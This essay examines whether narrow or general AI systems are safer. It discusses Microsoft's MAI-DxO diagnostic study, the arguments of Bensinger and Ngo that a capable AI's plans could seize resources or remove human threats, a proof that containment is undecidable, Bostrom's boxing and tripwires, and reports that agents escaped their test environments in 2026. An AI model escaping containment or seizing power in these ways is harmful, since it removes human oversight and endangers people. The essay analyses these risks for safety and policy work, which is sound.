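Developers have found general agents worth building. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic's agents discovered a new enzyme system. This is strong evidence against Drexler's claim that such agents offer no compelling value, and Branwen's prediction about their economic appeal has held up well.

Some evidence also suggests that agents do better research when they can explore more. The AI Scientist is an agent system that automates the whole research cycle, so it is nearly the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI despite the similar name. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that the system wrote better papers when it had more computing power to search through experiments. The system also did better with newer models, though a better model would presumably improve a tool as well. An automated reviewer scored the papers, so the scores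 may not fully reflect their scientific value. Agents that control real laboratories are at an earlier stage, and *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes only "early shoots".

These successes do not show that science needs a general agent, because companies have put far less effort into the alternatives. AlphaEvolve is closer to Drexler's picture, since its language model only suggests changes. OpenAI's mathematical agents were much more general, but people still chose the problems.

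A fairer test would give two teams the same model and the same budget. One team's model would start experiments by itself, and the other's would recommend them to a person for approval. How much the approval step slows the work would probably depend on the field. If approval takes an hour and a tuberculosis culture takes six weeks to grow, approval adds about 0.1% to the time. If an agent's steps take ten seconds each, an hour's wait before every step would make the work 361 times slower. Designs without a general agent therefore look most practical in laboratory science and least practical in programming and AI research, where competition between developers is strongest.

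Bengio and colleagues don't expect a safer design to win that competition by itself, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without building the most dangerous agents.

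## Microsoft's bounded superintelligence and the problem of containment

Bengio's Scientist AI would cover every subject but have no goals, whereas Microsoft has proposed limiting the subjects each system covers. In November 2025, the company announced a team, led by Microsoft AI chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, to build "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that would each focus on a domain such as medicine and have limited autonomy.

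### Why Suleyman expects the limits to help

Suleyman uses "containment" to mean securing and controlling a system, and "alignment" to mean making it care enough about people not to harm them. He has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how developers could guarantee the safety of an AI designed to keep getting smarter than people. Such a system would keep changing, so its developers would have to contain and align it constantly, as would every laboratory, start-up and government with a similar system.

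He would instead prefer to build a series of superintelligences for separate domains, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He doesn't argue for this in detail or explain how developers would keep a system inside its domain, but the basic idea is plausible. A system with only medical knowledge could not break into a bank's computers, and one that needed a doctor's approval for every action would have fewer chances to do damage.

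How much the limits achieve depends on the domain. Suleyman names three: medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. Diagnosing patients is a fairly well-defined task. A companion that helps people learn, work and cope with daily life would need to know about almost anything they care about. His hopes for energy include new materials, better batteries, carbon removal and fusion power, which together draw on much of physics, chemistry and engineering. If Bensinger is right that automating whole sciences takes a general reasoner, an energy superintelligence would be a general system that people used for energy research.

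Suleyman also acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Like Bengio, he thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to overcome this.

### How MAI-DxO diagnoses a patient

Suleyman's main example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that organises how language models work on a problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

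They turned each case into a step-by-step exercise. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If the file lacks a requested test result, this model makes up a plausible one, so that the missing result does not hint at the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

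Inside MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors.

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr Hypothesis | Lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses |
| Dr Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite |
| Dr Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would reveal little |
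| Dr Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's language model o3, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr Hypothesis suggested early on that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

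### The comparison with doctors

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, combining several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The human doctors averaged about 20% and the best of them got 41%, though Suleyman wrote that they "max out at about 20%". The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but this does not explain the gap between their scores and those of the AI systems, which tended to do slightly better on those cases than on the full set.

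The test conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage, though. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the published answers are online. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the doctors also could not consult colleagues, and that 21 is too few to support broad conclusions.

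The cases were unusual too, because every patient had something seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have a rare disease, and that a system flags 85% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 85 who have the disease and 495 who don't, so only about one in seven flagged patients would have the disease.

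### A medical use of a general model

o3 is a general-purpose language model that people also use to write code and solve mathematical problems. With a simple prompt, it accounts for 58.7 of the 65.6 percentage points between the doctors' average score and MAI-DxO's best. The panel made o3 much cheaper and slightly more accurate. Across models, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with larger gains for weaker models.

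Nori and colleagues attribute the high scores to breadth. They say the leading language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, which no single doctor can do. A second study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also suggests that the skill comes from the general model. It tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on the cases of real emergency patients whom doctors had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

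Since the 1960s, researchers have built truly narrow diagnostic programs that perform at expert level in areas such as kidney disease and trauma care. But specialists had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease, and this work kept the programs from spreading widely. A general model that could diagnose a wide range of conditions arrived before anyone had built narrow programs for all of medicine, much as Bensinger would have expected.

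The boundary around MAI-DxO therefore comes from its prompts and the surrounding software. In the test, it could only ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis, which strictly limited what it could affect. But the underlying model, o3, kept all its other abilities, and anybody with access to it could use them without the orchestrator. To limit the abilities themselves, Microsoft would have to train a model without them, and that model might lack some of the breadth that makes the system good at medicine.

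### What Microsoft has done since

Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* in October 2026, this time including doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors with references | Doctors without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

The references helped the doctors, but most of the gap remained. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The new study still did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess to compare the system's advice with that of doctors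 in a real hospital.

The newer version depends on general models as much as the first one did. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft is also building general models of its own. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also offers MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model for complex problems of any kind, and promotes its programming scores.

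Microsoft's leaders have continued to stress control in public. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella also wants broader access to AI. That may be hard to reconcile with Suleyman's worry about "bad actors", since wider access gives them more opportunities. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Suleyman's criticism that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control.

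### Bensinger's argument about plans

In his essay for MIRI, Bensinger argues that the danger lies in plans and does not depend on self-awareness or anything mysterious about agents. His view applies only to very hard goals, and diagnosing a patient is a modest goal compared with inventing fusion power.

His example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed. Imagine collecting every possible plan that would achieve this and choosing one at random, with some allowance for length. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

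1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan will usually produce knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost whatever its final goal.
3. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

If he is right, confining a system to energy research would not make it safe, because gathering resources and removing threats would help with energy research too.

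The argument's weak point is the random choice, because nobody picks plans that way. Bensinger replies that today's training methods produce systems whose plans will be more like random ones than like those of brilliant people. The biology projects of 2026 give this reply little support, since Claude designed protein binders much as a human specialist might have. But such goals may be too easy to test the argument, which is about technology far beyond what people can build. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard, but it doesn't test the argument either, because Bensinger means goals that require changing the physical world.

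Bensinger accepts that some plans for achieving hard goals are safe. He thinks developers need a system that draws on a much narrower range of plans that are still powerful enough to be useful. Suleyman wants something similar, but it is hard to check that the system stays within this range. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to inspect an AI that was developing nanotechnology and verify that it was thinking only about a particular room, or only about permitted topics. Prompting a general model to stick to medicine does not verify that it is thinking only about medicine.

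### Ngo's hope for uneven abilities

Richard Ngo gave a more hopeful reply to a similar argument by Yudkowsky. He agrees that an AI capable of groundbreaking science would not be narrow by current standards, but he hopes that its advantage over people will be much larger in science than in seizing power. Humans have the opposite profile, since they came to dominate the planet but have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that evolution selected people very strongly for pursuing goals, so an AI might surpass them at many intellectual tasks while being much less of an agent.

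Another participant objected that the order of events might be weak evidence of ability. Perhaps people were slow to prove the hypothesis because few cared about it. A fair comparison would need an alternative history in which proving it was one of humanity's main goals.

AI has since reversed the human order. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that another AI system lost money running a small shop. This supports Ngo, at least for the systems of 2026. But his point about evolution has weakened, because developers now train models to carry out long tasks and use computers, which are the skills that make a good agent.

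An uneven profile may also protect us only temporarily. Suppose seizing power takes the same level of skill as a major scientific breakthrough, and a system is a quarter as skilled at seizing power as at science. If both skills double every year, the system becomes dangerous two years after it can make the breakthrough. Ngo accepts that systems will eventually be general enough to take over even if that is not what they do best, but he is asking about the first systems able to do a scientific task important enough to change humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky expects even those to be dangerous, because he thinks intelligence and agency are very closely linked.

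### A theorem about predicting harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that mathematics sets a limit on containment. Their proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can solve it for every program and input.

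Suppose somebody claims to have written a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always works out in a finite time whether running that program would harm people. The proof shows that this is impossible:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation. If *T* stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise it does not.
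4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist.

For example, *T* might search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists. Running the search for a while and finding nothing would not settle this, because the number might be larger than any checked so far.

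Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no containment procedure could block all its harmful behaviour and allow everything else.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any single procedure that is right about every program, but people can still get the right answer for particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple computing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all, but by 2016 mathematicians had identified them for machines with up to four working states. The five-state case was much harder, and the best candidate then known ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping.

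Containment can also be less exact than the theorem requires. Developers can block every action they cannot show to be safe and accept that they will block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if the controls allow its harmless actions, so by their definition, leaving a system permanently switched off does not contain it. Controls this cautious might make a superintelligence much less useful, but the theorem does not establish how much less.

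Restricted systems avoid the problem more directly, because they lack the assumed ability to run any program. AlphaFold 2 passes a sequence through a fixed series of calculations and then stops. Developers can similarly limit the number of rounds in a diagnostic system and reject any output that is not a question, a test or a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis could still harm a patient, but predicting that harm is a medical problem that the halting problem does not make impossible.

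Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers. They doubt that a superintelligence could be useful under such restrictions, because people would want it to work on problems like epidemics and climate change. Suleyman faces the same difficulty with his energy domain, because strict limits suit a search for fusion power much less than they suit diagnosis.

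They also note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day without worrying about it. They think it is unclear whether anyone could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. This caution is reasonable, because people's confidence in phones comes from long experience with ordinary programs.

### Escapes and misuse

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes several ways to limit what an AI can do, which Alfonseca and colleagues summarise. Boxing restricts what the system can sense and affect. Stunting gives it inferior hardware or data. Tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. The limits on MAI-DxO are a form of boxing, and training a model only on medical data would be a form of stunting.

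Containment can fail long before AI reaches superintelligence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments. If a medical system built on a general model escaped, it would have all of that model's abilities, whereas a system that had learned only medicine could do much less.

Even a very narrow system can be dangerous if misused. The halicin team's toxicity model helped them avoid harmful molecules, but someone else could use such a model to look for poisons. Keeping the model within its domain would not prevent this, because both uses involve predicting toxicity. Its developers would have to control who could use it.

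## Laws and proposals that draw the line at generality

Bengio and Suleyman both expect safer designs to lose out to less restricted systems unless governments coordinate. To coordinate, governments would have to decide which systems to restrict, and breadth is one possible criterion. An essay by an American physicist, a bill before the US Congress and the European Union's AI Act all use it, with very different results.

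### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop developers from building systems that combine high levels of autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how broad and adaptable it is) and intelligence (how well it does cognitive tasks). Developers could still build systems that are high in only one or two of these. AlphaFold, which Aguirre lists as narrow AI, is extremely good at its task but has almost no breadth or autonomy.

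Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, learn new skills and apply its abilities in new fields. No single person can do this, and neither can the best models of 2026, which still fail at routine office work. But Aguirre wants governments to act before full AGI exists, because he thinks AI that matches human AI researchers would probably set off runaway progress.

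He also explains why breadth makes a system harder to control. A chess program may play moves nobody expected, but it will only play chess. A general model's range of abilities is also unpredictable, because it has to learn many different tasks to predict varied text well. GPT-4, for example, developed abilities its makers neither intended nor foresaw. This is a clearer argument for narrow systems than Suleyman's, though it doesn't address misuse.

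### Limits on computing power

Generality and autonomy are hard to measure, so Aguirre's firmest limits apply to computing power. He proposes capping the number of operations used to train a model and how fast the finished system can run. Security features built into AI chips would enforce both caps, along with laws. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

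He estimated that training a leading model of early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and that running one as fast as people process text took roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A data centre limited to 10¹⁸ operations a second could run between 100 and 1,000 copies at that speed. If each copy reasoned at length and needed 1,000 times as much computing, the centre could run one at most.

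A cap on training alone would miss the abilities that models gain from longer reasoning. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in an early ARC-AGI test. At that rate, a few thousand puzzles could take as much computing as training a leading model.

Computing power is only a rough guide to what Aguirre wants to restrict. A huge weather model could exceed the cap while a smaller but more general system stayed below it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. If efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to exclude the same systems.

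Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so they would have to pay even if they had taken care. Developers of more limited systems would be shielded from this liability. The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone could build them. Since Aguirre considers superhuman AGI inherently uncontrollable, this requirement would effectively ban it.

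### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement.

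Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system, not necessarily a broad one, that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the first definition in the introduced bill as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference could decide whether some models are legal. Suppose a model does better than people on 40 of 100 varied tasks, equally well on 30 and worse on 30. It matches or exceeds people on 70 tasks, arguably a broad range, but it beats them on fewer than half.

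Both versions are closer to the usual definitions of AGI than to those of superintelligence. Under the wording in the summary, a prosecutor might be able to base a case on a 2024 model such as o1 or Claude 3.5, both of which Aguirre gives as examples of general AI at an average human level. The result would also depend on whether the model was compared with average people or with experts, and on who chose the tasks.

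The pause has a more definite limit. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and that after the pause companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell such systems. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, so the pause would cover new models trained with as much computation as OpenAI had already used for a model by 2023.

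The bill's widest provision bans any system that has even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system could have any of these traits without being general, so even a program that only designs better neural networks could be banned.

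Violators of the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. That bill would draw the line at a single kind of research instead of at generality.

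### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows general-purpose models but places extra duties on their developers. The Act's definition, quoted by the policy group Open Future (2025), covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how they are put on the market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

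The European Commission needed a way to apply this definition, so it published guidelines in July 2025. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the working test, which has two parts:

1. Training the model took more than 10²³ operations.
2. The model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission's consultation draft suggested a lower figure of 10²² operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that an introductory recital in the Act also associates significant generality with at least a billion parameters. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

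The test is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, and one above it can fall outside the definition, depending on whether it shows significant generality. The Commission has not defined "significant generality", but it gives examples of models that probably fall outside the definition, such as those built for weather modelling.

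This shortcut is sensible because a model trained on that much varied text will usually be broad. But the test measures the size of the training run and the type of output, so someone still has to judge breadth in the hard cases.

Above 10²⁵ operations, developers must also address systemic risk, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The US bill would pause development at the same threshold.

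### Three systems under the three texts

The table shows how each text would apply to AlphaFold 2, to a leading language model whose owner uses it only for mathematics, and to an agent that can plan and carry out research in many fields, including AI. No court has ruled on these cases, so the entries give the most natural reading of each text.

| System | Aguirre's proposal | Sanders and Casar's bill | EU AI Act |
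|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Allowed as narrow AI | Probably allowed, unless it could help design a biological weapon | Outside the rules for general-purpose models |
| General language model used only for mathematics | Allowed as a tool if people keep control and it stays within the computing caps | Banned if it has a precursor trait; otherwise, a new one above 10²⁵ operations would have to wait for the pause to end | Allowed, with the duties of a general-purpose model |
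| General research agent | Restricted more tightly as its autonomy, breadth and skill increase | Banned if it can automate AI research | Allowed, with duties for the developer of the underlying model once it is on the market |

AlphaFold 2 is well below the computing limit in the US bill. To reach 10²⁵ operations in its eleven days of training, each of its 128 processor cores would have needed to do about 80 quadrillion operations a second, far beyond the speed of any chip. It is less clear whether the rule on biological weapons would allow AlphaFold 2. Predicting protein shapes might help someone design a toxin, so a strict reading could ban the program even though it is very narrow.

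A law based on a system's abilities could treat the mathematical model differently from a law based on its use. The US bill covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, and an instruction to stick to mathematics is very easy to remove. The EU definition applies regardless of how a company markets a model. Both would treat Microsoft's diagnostic system much like the general models it runs on. Aguirre gives more weight to how people use a system, since a broad model can be permitted if its autonomy is low. By contrast, a model trained only to write proofs might exceed 10²³ operations and still fall outside the EU rules because it could do nothing else.

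The texts differ most on the research agent. Aguirre would restrict it mainly because it acts by itself, so the same model might be acceptable if people approved each step. The US bill would ban it even under close supervision if it could automate AI research. The EU would allow it, and might not apply its general-purpose rules to a model that a company used only for research before release. Those rules might therefore not cover OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model. The US bill, by contrast, would cover internal use as well as public release, according to Reason.

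### What the bans would cost science

Critics argue that such a ban would stop much of the progress AI is now making. Reason supports this with the sponsors' own statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is one of the forbidden traits. The argument is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's figures show that Claude writes most of the company's code and leads some of its research. Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude agents found the CRISPR-like enzyme system, so banning the model for its AI research would also take it away from mathematicians and biologists.

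A developer could try to remove the forbidden trait and keep the rest. The sponsors' summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But programming is central to AI research, and Claude also uses it to write formal proofs and search DNA databases. Removing a model's ability to do AI research without damaging its ability to do these other tasks looks very difficult.

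Defenders of a ban reply that people can get most of the benefits from tools. According to Roll Call, Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and hoped the technology would lead to "medical breakthroughs". Aguirre argues that developers can probably create a score for almost any well-defined task and then train a narrow system to do it better than people. AlphaFold's record supports this, but many scientific problems have no reliable score, and someone has to define the task first.

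Some supporters also compare general AI to stem cells, which can become many kinds of tissue but are especially likely to turn cancerous. An adult body has over 30 trillion cells and keeps only about 200,000 stem cells in reserve. The comparison illustrates well why specialisation can be safer, but it also raises a problem for a complete ban, because specialised cells develop from more general ones. AlphaProof likewise started from a language model trained on ordinary text.

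Aguirre's version of the reply relies on what he calls Tool AI, which combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI at about the level of an ordinary person, under guaranteed human control. The Virtual Lab, in which a general model planned the work around specialist programs, was close to this. The US bill might ban that general model for matching people across a broad range of tasks, so Aguirre's defence of Tool AI doesn't necessarily support the bill.

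Critics therefore need something like Bensinger's claim that, in practice, automating a whole science takes a general reasoner. They must also show that people working with permitted tools would be much slower. Supporters of a strict limit on breadth must show that science divides into tasks that narrow systems can do, with people choosing the tasks and combining the results. Aguirre needs only the weaker premise that science can do without autonomy, even if it needs breadth.

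His premise is most plausible in laboratory work, where experiments are so slow that waiting for a person's approval matters little. It is least plausible in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents worked through billions of tokens in a few days. A ban on autonomous general agents would probably slow mathematics much more than medicine, which most people would accept more readily than the reverse.

Someone can also support a ban while accepting that it would mean giving up many discoveries. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Similarly, Bensinger agrees with the critics that automating science will take general reasoners, but he expects those same systems to kill everyone, so he sees the critics' premise as a reason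 to stop.
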